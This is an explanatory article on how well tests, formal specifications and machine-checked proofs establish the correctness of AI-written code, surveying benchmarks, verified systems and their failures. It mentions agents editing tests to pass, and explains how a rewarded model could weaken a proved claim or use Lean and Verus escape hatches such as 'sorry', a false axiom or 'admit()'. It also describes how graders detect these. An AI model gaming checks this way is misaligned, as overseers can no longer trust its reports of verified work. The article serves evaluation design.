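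The supplied English requirements were a control to separate the benefit of a clear description from that of a proof. They use fixed sentence patterns, such as "when this happens, the system shall do that". With them, the agent passed the hidden tests on 97.8% of issues, but only 80.0% remained after the audit. With formal specifications, adding the proof requirement lowered the success rate by only 0.9 points on average. Ma, Mikek and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap left by the tests.

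That conclusion goes further than the evidence because the two groups faced different checks. Language-model judges decided whether each patch in the formal group matched a proved program, and they rejected only 24 of 4,987 submissions across the runs for which the paper gives counts. The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that they did not run the counterexample audit on these patches. The audit might have found faults in them too.

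The English requirements also seem to have helped considerably. Under the same kind of audit, 80.0% of issues remained solved with them and 58.2% without them, if the disputed figure for unaided patches is right.

When the agent had to write its own formal specification, its pass rate over four runs with Nagini was a quarter of a percentage point lower than with the issue alone, a difference well within chance variation. On SWE-Bench Pro, the pass rate was about ten points lower.

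The difficulty was deciding what to specify. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked for only a specification and a program that satisfied it. In each of four runs with Nagini, the program verified in at least 499 of 500 cases. But when three language-model auditors voted on each specification, only 46.0% passed with Nagini, 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean, an average of about 56%.

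Most of the rejected specifications left out something that the issue required. A specification might describe one function perfectly but omit another that also needed to change. Success varied a lot between attempts at the same issue. Over four runs with Nagini, 72% of issues got an acceptable specification at least once, but only 24% got one in every run.

The researchers audited specifications that the agent had written alongside its patches. Of those written with a patch that failed the tests, 92% were faulty. Even when the patch passed, 51% were faulty.

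### When is a different program a wrong program?

The audit in SWE-Proof uses the developers' fix as its standard of correctness, which may be stricter than the issue. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jansson, a JSON library. The description asks for a function that returns the number of elements in an object, or 0 if its argument is not an object. The developers' version returns −1 if the argument is not an object. Three language models wrote functions that return 0 as described, although all three failed to compile for another reason. An audit that treated the developers' code as the standard would count the 0 as an error.

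SWE-Proof has some protection against this. According to the appendix, an auditor had to show that the patch violated the formal specification, and the researchers discarded findings about behavior that the task did not require. However, agents wrote the specifications from the developers' fixes and the hidden tests, so a specification can include a choice by the developers that was not in the issue.

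This happened with an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. One of the library's functions returns a list of thresholds for turning a classifier's scores into yes-or-no answers. The person who reported the issue complained that the first threshold can be greater than 1, which makes no sense for a probability, and suggested limiting it to 1. The developers set it to infinity instead, and the hidden tests require infinity. A patch that follows the suggestion therefore fails the tests and would also violate the specification.

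Such cases also inflate the benefit of a supplied specification, because the specification has to mention infinity and so gives the agent information it could not get from the issue. The researchers allowed this kind of disclosure in 11 to 37 of the 500 specifications (2 to 7%), depending on the verifier, so it could account for a noticeable part of the gain.

Probably fewer than 31.5% of passing patches are actually wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu found that a similar share of patches differed from the developers' fixes, but they were certain of an error in fewer than a third of those. The rest could still be wrong, and the patches came from different agents. The SWE-Proof audit could also miss errors, because it searched for counterexamples and counted an inconclusive search as a pass.

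The 85.0% pass rate may also be too low, because some of the 75 patches that failed the hidden tests may have been correct. OpenAI found that at least 82 problems in the same benchmark have flawed tests. Claude Opus 4.8 failed only 75 problems, so it must have passed at least seven of those 82, perhaps by guessing the unstated details or remembering the developers' fixes.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how much unstated details matter on SWE-Milestone, another benchmark for coding agents. Of 98 graded tasks, 25 had a test that depended on a name or file path the agent could not infer. Groups of code that depended on such a detail failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for comparable groups that did not. Removing a single hidden name from the correct solution stopped the tests compiling in 126 of 128 cases. Excluding the affected tests left the ranking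 of the agents largely unchanged, so the problem distorts absolute scores more than comparisons between agents.

An audit is fairer if the agent is told about the extra requirements in advance. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) took requirements from human reviewers' comments on real code changes and included them in 303 repair tasks. Each task has one set of tests for the repair and another for the reviewers' requirements. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the first set, and 221 of these (34%) failed the second. These failures are easier to interpret than those in SWE-Proof because the agent knew about the requirements. But a patch that ignores a reviewer's request may still fix the original bug, so passing both sets is a stricter standard than repairing the code.

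### When the tests don't cover the change

Benchmark creators choose tasks with at least one test that detects the original problem, but everyday software projects often have no such test. Chong and colleagues studied 212 past changes (187 bug fixes and 25 small feature additions) to eight open-source C projects, including the video library FFmpeg. Each change affected a single function, and the median bug fix was four lines long. The researchers gave three models the relevant file and the developers' description of the change, and allowed one attempt with no feedback.

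They then ran each project's test suite where one was available. GPT-4o's code passed in 124 cases, failed in 19 and did not compile in 14. Two doctoral students also compared every patch with the developers' version and traced what it would do on relevant inputs. In the seven projects with test suites, they judged 60 of GPT-4o's patches correct. Even if all 60 were among the 124 that passed, at least 64 passing patches (52%) were wrong. The same calculation gives minimums of 64% for Ministral3 and 44% for Qwen3-Coder, two smaller models that run on a personal computer.

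The main reason is that developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. The existing suite can then show whether a patch broke something else, but not whether it fixed the bug. In some cases GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, which passed because the original code already did. On FFmpeg, its patches passed all 56 test runs, but the students judged only 10 of its 75 patches correct.

These figures therefore come from a much weaker kind of test than SWE-bench uses, and from older models (GPT-4o from 2024 and the other two from 2025), so they are a poor guide to how often current models make mistakes. A newer model would probably write fewer wrong patches, but a suite with no test for the bug would still not identify them.

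## What does an accepted proof establish, and what does it leave open?

An accepted proof establishes that the code meets its specification on every input the precondition allows, provided that the checker is sound, the axioms are true and the code that runs is the code in the proof. Because the proof covers all of those inputs, it can't miss a bug for lack of a test, as FFmpeg's test suite did. Concluding that the program is right also requires believing that the specification matches what its users need.

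### What the guarantee assumes

No tool can fully check a specification against its author's intent, because the intent exists only in ordinary language or in someone's head. An assumption that nothing satisfies is harder to notice than the overly weak or strict postconditions in the earlier examples. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a case from FaithformBench, a benchmark for systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. One system received the false step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. The system's Lean translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem has no counterexample, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

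The same thing can happen to a program. If the precondition of `maximum` required a list to be sorted, non-empty and of length zero, no list could satisfy it, so every program would meet the specification. Rewarding a model for each accepted proof also encourages it to weaken the claim instead of fixing the code, much as agents in the earlier experiments edited tests. Even without such a reward, a well-formed statement is often the wrong one. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they benefit from the view that specifications need experts, but readers can check the 3^x example by hand.

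A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement, which is a different sense of "sound" from the one used for specifications. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks it hardly matters if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small checker will reject it and the model can try again. This argument is strong for Lean, whose kernel is small and has independently written alternatives. It is weaker for Dafny and Verus, whose users must also trust the translation into logical formulas and a solver with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A model that makes millions of attempts is also more likely to trigger a bug in the checker than a person who writes one honest proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that people now consider this possibility when they discuss new Lean proofs.

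A proof is also only as reliable as its axioms. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard ones that few people worry about, but proofs about real systems often add their own. The Ethereum Foundation lists four in a Lean verification of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. One is that a channel between the simulated processor and its host is switched off, so the proof doesn't apply to a machine with the channel on. A self-contradictory axiom is much worse, because it can be used to prove any statement, including false ones such as "the last element of a list is its maximum".

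The code that runs may also differ from the code in the proof. A theorem about a Lean function doesn't cover the compiler that turns the function into machine code or the runtime code that manages its memory. kirancodes.me reports that fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.

The gap is wider when a language model reads a program in one language and writes a formal model of it in another. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case in which researchers asked Claude to model the database Etcd's version of Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent across machines. Claude essentially reproduced the model in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In the benchmark that included this task, frontier models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.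 A mechanical translator is easier to trust because fixing one of its rules corrects every translation that uses the rule. Running the formal model and the program on the same inputs can also expose differences between them.

Another remedy is to prove properties of the compiled machine code, so that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did this for libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. People still have to trust the specifications and the rules for how the processor behaves, which total about 26,000 lines. That is only 0.4% of the length of the proof, but still a lot to get right.

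A proof establishes only the properties in its specification. Under *partial correctness*, any answer the program returns must be right, so a program that loops forever meets this standard. *Total correctness* also requires the program to finish. Dafny checks termination by default, and Lean normally requires it before a function's definition can be used in proofs. Neither standard limits running time. A sorting program that tries every possible order of a list until it finds a sorted one is totally correct, but on a list of 20 items it could need more than two quintillion attempts.

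### Escape hatches

Verifiers let authors skip parts of a proof, which is useful while they are still working on it. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof:

```
theorem last_is_max (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) :
    ∀ y ∈ xs, y ≤ xs.getLast h := by
  sorry
```

This theorem claims that no element of a list exceeds the last one, which is false for [5, 3, 1]. Lean accepts the file anyway, with a warning. An added axiom has the same effect without the warning:

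```
axiom anything : False

theorem last_is_max (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) :
    ∀ y ∈ xs, y ≤ xs.getLast h :=
  anything.elim
```

`False` is the proposition that has no proof, and adding it as an axiom makes every other claim provable. A benchmark that only searched submissions for the word `sorry` would miss such an axiom. Lean's command `#print axioms last_is_max` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. It shows `sorryAx` for the first version and `anything` for the second. A grader can reject any proof whose list goes beyond the standard axioms.

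The grader also has to check that the theorem proved is the one requested. Otherwise a model could submit a valid proof of an easier claim, or keep the theorem's wording and change a definition it uses. Keles reports that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. The tool checks a submission against a trusted copy of the statement and a list of permitted axioms.

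Verus has several escape hatches:

- `assume(p)` makes the verifier treat the condition `p` as true from that point on.
- `admit()` has the effect of assuming something false, so everything after it verifies.
- `external_body` makes the verifier trust a function's specification without looking at the code inside.
- `assume_specification` attaches a trusted specification to an existing function, such as one from Rust's standard library.

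The last-element function would verify against the full specification of a maximum if `admit()` were on its last line. The `--no-cheating` flag makes Verus reject code that uses such constructs. This suits a benchmark of small, self-contained tasks but is too strict for many real projects, which call unverified outside code and must make assumptions about it. The practical course for these projects is to publish their assumptions and test each one, as the SWE-Proof researchers did with their axioms.

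### Specifications that a trivial program satisfies

A genuine proof that uses none of the escape hatches can still have little value, because the claim it proves can be nearly empty. FVAPPS, a 2025 benchmark of programming-interview problems, has Lean specifications written by a language model. In one of its tasks, the program must find the least money a candidate can spend to win every vote in an election. Each voter will vote for the candidate if paid their price, or for free once enough other people have voted for the candidate.

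The specification has four properties. The cost must not be negative, must not exceed the sum of all the prices, and must be zero if every voter would join without anyone else's support. The fourth property restates the third for the case of a single such voter with a price of 5.

A program that ignores its input and returns 0 satisfies all four. Suppose there are two voters, with prices of 5 and 3, and each will join for free once the other has. The right answer is 3, because after the cheaper voter is paid, the other joins for free. A single test with this input would expose the fault, but Lean would accept a complete proof that the program meets the specification.

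Each property is true of the right answer, so the specification is sound, but it is badly incomplete because nothing in it requires the plan to win any votes. A list of true and relevant-looking properties can easily seem more thorough than it is. A useful check is whether the specification rules out a few trivial programs, such as one that always returns zero or one that returns its input unchanged.

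### Specifications that give away the program

A specification can also reveal too much. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, illustrate this with the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. In a shortened form, their first specification of a function `f` is:

```
def fibSpec (f : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  match n with
  | 0 => f 0 = 0
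  | 1 => f 1 = 1
  | k + 2 => f (k + 2) = f k + f (k + 1)
```

To get a program, a model only has to turn each equation into a line of code. The proof is then trivial, because each line of the program matches the equation it came from. Thakur and colleagues call such a specification *computable*, meaning that Lean can evaluate its conditions directly. They wrote CLEVER's specifications in a *non-computable* style, which states a relation between inputs and outputs and gives Lean nothing to run. For the Fibonacci numbers, it amounts to this:

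```
inductive Fib : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | zero : Fib 0 0
  | one : Fib 1 1
  | step (n a b : Nat) :
      Fib n a → Fib (n + 1) b → Fib (n + 2) (a + b)
```

`Fib n a` means that a is the nth Fibonacci number, and the program must satisfy `Fib n (f n)` for every n. By the last rule, if a and b are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, their sum is the next one. Lean can't execute these rules as a function, so a model can no longer paste them into its program.

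Gloeckle and colleagues rightly object that the second version still reveals the recursion. Its three rules correspond to the three lines of the obvious program. The proof now needs induction, but it has only one short case for each rule. The change of style prevents literal copying but hides very little from a model that can read Lean.

Another of CLEVER's examples shows that rewriting a specification to prevent copying can weaken it. The task is to return true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most a given limit. The computable version states this directly, and GPT-4o copied it into a program with a trivial proof. The non-computable version splits the condition into four implications:

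- if the result is true, the list is a palindrome;
- if the result is true, the sum is within the limit;
- if the list is not a palindrome, the result is false;
- if the sum is over the limit, the result is false.

GPT-4o wrote a sensible program for this version, but its proof failed. The last two conditions are only the contrapositives of the first two, so they add no new requirement. The specification as printed in the paper never requires the result to be true for a palindrome with a small sum, so it also accepts a program that always returns false.

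Gloeckle and colleagues restrict the program instead of disguising the specification. Their system, WybeCoder, accepts specifications that contain a complete recursive definition, but the model has to write imperative code, which updates variables step by step. For the Fibonacci numbers, the model has to come up with two things that the specification doesn't contain: a loop that keeps the two latest values, and an invariant, here that the two variables hold the ith and (i+1)th Fibonacci numbers. It then has to prove that each pass through the loop preserves the invariant.

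This rule needs enforcement because WybeCoder's programs live inside Lean and can call any Lean function. A model could wrap the recursive definition in a single `return` statement and submit it as an imperative program. To prevent this, the researchers allow only constant-time operations in the parts of the program that perform the computation. A language model judges whether each submission complies, so a score under this rule depends on that judge as well as on Lean's kernel.

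Leakage is mostly a problem for measuring a model's ability. If the specification is right, a program copied from it is right too, and the proof is as good as any other. (The copied Fibonacci program is very slow, since its two recursive calls lead to about 40 billion calls at n = 50, but a specification without a time limit permits that.) However, the user loses an independent check, because a mistake in the specification is copied into the program and the proof is still accepted.

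Leakage is a more serious problem for benchmark scores. Gloeckle and colleagues find it common in VERINA, and say it is unclear how much of the 96.8% that the company Harmonic reported on that benchmark reflects real advances in writing code. For some tasks, leakage is unavoidable. Thakur and colleagues left out a HumanEval problem on the MD5 checksum, and they point out that a specification of MD5 has to describe the exact computation.

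### Are proofs about programs worth believing?

Some critics have doubted that formal proofs deserve much confidence, even with a good specification. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result elsewhere without trouble, not because someone has derived it formally. They argued that this process never begins for proofs about programs, which are so long and dull that nobody reads them. They also expected that specifications of real systems would be as long and complicated as the systems, and that success with small algorithms would not carry over to large programs.

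Dijkstra dismissed the article as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". A better reply is that machine checking removes the need for readers. Hand-written proofs need readers because people make mistakes in long arguments, but a checker applies the same rules to every line. People can then concentrate on the checker, which many projects share, and on the specification, which can be far shorter than the proof.

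The critics' prediction about large programs has also held up poorly. The operating-system kernel seL4, with about 8,700 lines of C, has had a machine-checked proof of functional correctness since 2009. Thakur and colleagues estimate that the proof took more than 20 person-years, which for some time supported the critics' argument that such proofs were impractical. The libsignal proofs suggest that language models are making them more practical.

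The worry about scrutiny still applies to specifications and models. Keles notes that people trusted seL4 and CompCert, a verified C compiler, after extensive peer review and after others had built on them, and bugs still turned up. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and reviewers can't examine all of it as closely. He wants people to state which properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He also argues in favor of testing that a person can read and confirm a bug report, while a claim about all inputs can fail because of one mistake in a definition.

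The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof is about an abstract program, in which each instruction has exactly the effect the rules specify, but a running program is a physical process. Whether a particular chip follows the rules is an empirical question that deduction can't settle. Fetzer concluded that verification can't guarantee how a program will perform on a real machine, even in principle.

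Ten computer scientists replied with an angry letter to the journal, complaining that Fetzer had misrepresented the aims of their field. In a calmer response in 1989, the logician Jon Barwise argued that a proof about a mathematical model is a real proof, and that whether the model fits the machine is a separate question, as it is everywhere in applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will hold also assumes that the steel is as strong as its supplier claims.

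Fetzer's premise seems right, but it rules out only certainty about a physical machine. Testing can't provide that certainty either, since a chip that worked yesterday may fail today. The premise doesn't show that a proof is weak evidence. If we have good reason to think that a processor follows its rules, a proof based on those rules gives us nearly as good a reason to think that the program will meet its specification. Fetzer's argument is mainly a reason to state what the model of the machine assumes.

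### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

A project from October 2026 provides an example of such a statement for widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company, to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 libraries. Claude wrote the proofs. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by fuzzing. Each library has one or more entry points, small test programs that pass generated data to some of its functions.

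Fuzzing can show only that no crash has turned up so far. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that cover 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB. They establish that the program exits normally on each such input, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code as a check). The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

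Smith (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, while Keles writes of a billion. Either way, nobody will read them in full, so confidence in them has to come from the checker, the property being proved and the model of the machine.

The property is easy to understand, which avoids many of the specification problems above, but it is much weaker than correctness. An image library could decode every picture as a black square and still satisfy it, unless the test program contains an assertion about the picture. The proofs also don't cover functions that the entry points never call, and EconoTimes notes that they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

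Claude found bugs during the work, some of which had gone unnoticed for years, and patched them. Where a proof needed a patch, the guarantee covers the patched code and not older versions. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove. The 123 libraries are therefore the successes, and their number doesn't show how often the method fails.

The model of the machine adds further conditions. It describes single-threaded programs that run on RISC-V processors with a fixed memory budget, and it includes a formal description of how Linux behaves. Each program is static, meaning that one file contains all the library code it needs, and uses musl, a compact version of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a different C library that the program loads when it starts. A proof about one compiled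 file doesn't carry over to another, even if both come from the same source code.

Two versions of the same function can differ greatly in size. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, compares two versions of `strcmp`, which compares pieces of text. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps, while the glibc version that runs on his team's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

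His team has proved a security property of a small x86 program that includes glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The proof assumes one specific processor model, a kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no interference from outside the program. It doesn't rule out the program crashing or getting stuck in glibc's startup code, before the program's own code begins.

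## How often do tests expose faults in code that passed a proof check?

The answer depends mostly on what the proof covers. Long testing campaigns on the compiler CompCert and three verified distributed systems found many faults, but almost all were in code that the proofs didn't cover. Tests expose faults in verified code more often when language models write both the programs and the specifications. When Vempaty and colleagues had a model write Dafny programs for three Python benchmarks, tests rejected 6.5% to 38% of the programs the verifier had accepted, and most of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

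### Random tests of a verified compiler

CompCert has a machine-checked proof that its optimising stages preserve the meaning of the program they compile. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one output differs from the rest, the compiler that produced it is probably wrong, so the test doesn't require knowing the right output in advance.

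Testing with Csmith works only if each test program has a single correct output. Csmith therefore has to avoid all 191 kinds of operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert was no exception, and this function exposed one of its faults:

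```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The part in brackets is 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1. CompCert's version returned 0 because it compared the values as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into a very large value. This fault and five similar ones were in the front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction field holds only 16 bits, but the description set no limit, so CompCert produced instructions containing numbers that do not fit, such as −44,432. The assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, rejected them. The proof was valid for the processor in the description, which differed from the real one.

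Yang and colleagues used Csmith to test CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code bugs in its verified middle stages. They found such bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers they tested. They had designed Csmith mainly to find faults in these stages, which makes the result more convincing. The result doesn't extend to all of C, because Csmith's programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers.

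The main developer of CompCert responded by extending the proof to part of the front end. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code bugs.

### Where the faults lay in verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. IronFleet has proofs in Dafny, while Verdi and Chapar have proofs in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Code review and testing turned up 16 bugs:

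| Component | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interface to network, disk and memory | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the interface bugs were in unverified code that did not behave as the proofs assumed. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data to disk after every 1,000 events but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data.

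One of Verdi's eight bugs was a crash in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function calls itself once for each entry that another server is missing, and it ran out of memory when that server was more than 500,000 requests behind. Its logic was right, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The bug in IronFleet's specification had not yet caused any wrong behavior. IronFleet correctly ignored duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn off duplicate detection, and Dafny still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had never meant to prove this property. In Chapar, an assertion in an example client repeated the condition of the `if` statement around it, so it could never fail.

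The most serious faults were in IronFleet's tools. The package combined a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, so the solver crashed at startup. A build script read Dafny's summary, which listed no errors, and stopped before the line that reported the crash. The script therefore marked any program as verified, even one that asserted `false`.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and found no faults in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which servers agree on the data, despite looking for them. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. The difference supports the value of the proofs, but the counts are not directly comparable because the unverified systems had many more features and users.

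### Fuzzing a verified compression library

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a similar pattern in a test from April 2026. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved that decompressing its output returns the original data for any input under a gigabyte. Claude was asked to find faults in the code, with the proofs and documentation removed so that it would not know the code was verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, nearly 106 million executions.

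Testing found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The buffer overflow was in Lean's runtime, which adds 24 bytes to the size of each array it creates. If a file specifies a size of 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23, and the runtime reserves only 23 bytes for far more data. The other fault was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs. It used the size stated in a ZIP file without checking it, so a 156-byte file could make it run out of memory.

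The clean result for the library is weaker evidence for its proofs than it seems, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in code without proofs. The tools also looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and those checks would not reveal that a file had decompressed to the wrong contents.

It is not always clear which code a claim of verification covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries. CE Labs, which makes the libraries, replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both statements could be true if the faults are in unverified parts of libraries that CE Labs presents as verified.

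### Accepted programs with nothing to prove

In these systems, people chose which properties to prove. Vempaty and colleagues examined what happens when a language model chooses them. They argue that a single "verified" rate combines three separate questions: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures the requirement.

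To measure the first two, they reproduced a 2025 pipeline in which a model writes Dafny code and the Dafny compiler translates it into Python. They drew ten samples from Claude Opus 4.7 for each problem in three benchmarks. They counted a sample as referring to the specification if at least one `ensures` line named a predicate or function from a separate specification file.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
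|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Dafny, of all samples | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Has a postcondition, of accepted samples | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Refers to the specification, of accepted samples | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Fails tests, of accepted samples that ran | 6.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

So 94.7% of the accepted samples on HumanEval had no postcondition. For the maximum task, one such program could be the earlier last-element method in Dafny without its `ensures` line. Dafny would still check the index, but nothing would relate `max` to the list's elements, so Dafny would also accept `max := 0`.

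The model was probably copying its prompt, where the example has no postcondition, only `expect` statements with sample answers. Dafny assumes that these hold when it verifies a program and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues kept the original prompt. They object to using the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness, not to the pipeline itself, which did what its designers intended. They tested only one model with this prompt, so the figures may not apply to other pipelines.

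Code can be correct without referring to the specification. A programmer can write the full requirement for a maximum directly after `ensures`, without naming a predicate, and the proof will be just as strong. The check for this reference would reject that program but accept one whose postcondition names a predicate that is always true. A program with no postcondition may also be correct, since a postcondition describes the result and doesn't change how the code computes it.

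On HumanEval, 94.2% of the accepted samples without a postcondition passed the tests, compared with 80.2% of those with one. Samples without a postcondition also had a higher pass rate on the other two benchmarks, by 6.5 percentage points on LeetCodeDataset and 9.4 on LiveCodeBench.

The model chose when to write a postcondition and may have done so more often on harder problems, so the results don't show that writing postconditions makes code worse. Only 86 of the HumanEval samples had a postcondition, and with ten samples per problem, these could come from as few as nine problems.

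The failure rate also depends on the tests. With the enlarged HumanEval suite from EvalPlus, 1,270 of the 1,640 samples passed. Dafny had accepted 1,625, so at least 355 accepted samples (22%) failed, more than three times as many as with the original tests.

### Failures despite a specification

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own pipeline, VCG, which doesn't allow empty proofs of this kind. One agent divides a problem into components, and others write a specification, code and proof for each. Every component must refer to its specification and pass the examples in the problem description. Dafny then translates the components into Rust.

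They counted a program as fully verified only if every component met these conditions. Some of these programs still failed hidden tests:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Fully verified | Fail hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust (208 short problems) | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest (687 LeetCode problems) | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

When code that passed a proof check fails a test, an incomplete specification is an obvious possible cause, because the same model writes the specification and the code and can misread the task in both. It is also possible that each component meets its own specification but the program as a whole does the wrong thing. Dafny's translation into Rust might contain an error, or the code that passes data between the test and the program might change a value. A correct program might also be too slow, or a test might have the wrong expected answer.

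The totals don't show how often each of these happened. Someone has to test the specifications to find out whether they were at fault.

### Running a postcondition on wrong answers

If a computer can evaluate a postcondition, a tester can apply it to a wrong output and see whether it rejects that output.

Xie and colleagues tested postconditions while building VeriContest. Their tool, Post2Exe, translates a Verus postcondition into an ordinary Rust program. For example, "no element exceeds the result" becomes a loop that compares each element with the result. The tool then runs this program on negative tests, which pair a valid input with a wrong output, to check that the postcondition rejects them all, as a complete one would.

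The wrong outputs came from three sources. A language model wrote five subtly faulty versions of each solution, a mutation tool made small edits to the correct code, and a script changed correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1 or reversing a list. The median problem had 2,610 negative tests.

LeetCode problem 34 shows how this works. The input is a sorted list and a target number, and the program must return the positions of the target's first and last occurrences, or [−1, −1] if the target is absent. For the list [2, 4, 4, 7] and the target 4, the answer is [1, 2], counting from 0. The original postcondition amounted to this:

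- The result has two entries.
- If the target is absent, both entries are −1.
- If the first entry is −1, the target is absent.
- If the first entry is 0 or more, it is the position of the first occurrence and no greater than the second entry.
- If the second entry is 0 or more, it is the position of the last occurrence.
- Either both entries are −1 or neither is.

One of the negative tests used the output [−9, −8], and the postcondition accepted it. The output has two entries, and neither is −1. The other four conditions all begin with "if", and each "if" part is false because the target is present and neither entry is −1 or greater. A program could return [−9, −8] whenever it found the target and still pass verification.

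Xie and colleagues added a requirement that each entry be either −1 or at least 0. The target is present in the list above, so neither entry can be −1. Both must therefore be at least 0, which makes the first entry the position of the first occurrence and the second the position of the last, so the only result allowed is [1, 2].

Post2Exe could translate 854 of the benchmark's 1,006 postconditions and exposed 60 of those 854 (7%) as incomplete. Verus had already accepted a proof for each of these problems, and the code had passed the tests on LeetCode or Codeforces, another programming site. Neither check could reveal an incomplete postcondition, because correct code satisfies it too.

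The other 152 postconditions contained statements that the tool couldn't run, such as claims about infinitely many values. People reviewed these by hand and found 13 more that were incomplete. The tool is less useful where specifications are hardest to get right. It failed to translate 5% of the postconditions for easy LeetCode problems and 18% for hard ones.

When Claude Opus 4.7 attempted problem 34 from scratch, it wrote a correct program but proved only that the result has two entries. Verus accepted the proof and the program passed every test, so only a check of the specification could show that the proof gave almost no evidence of correctness.

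The same weakness was common in VCG. Of its 1,545 verified programs for VeriContest, 1,316 passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of those also passed the benchmark's checks on preconditions and postconditions. Faulty specifications therefore probably caused many of the 229 test failures, though probably not all. A specification can also fail these checks without harming the code, for example because its precondition is unnecessarily strict.

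### Testing the specifications of Lean benchmarks

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* applies the same idea to specifications in Lean. Its tool uses a form of property-based testing, generating wrong outputs and checking whether the specification accepts any of them.

One example in the paper is a program that decides whether a list is a rotation of a sorted list, as [3, 1, 2] is. A draft postcondition said that if the result is true, the list has this form. The tool changed the correct answer for [1, 2, 3] from true to false, and the postcondition still held. A program that always returned false would have met the specification. The corrected postcondition says that the result is true if and only if the list has this form. The same test would expose the fault in CLEVER's palindrome specification, discussed earlier, which also accepts a program that always returns false.

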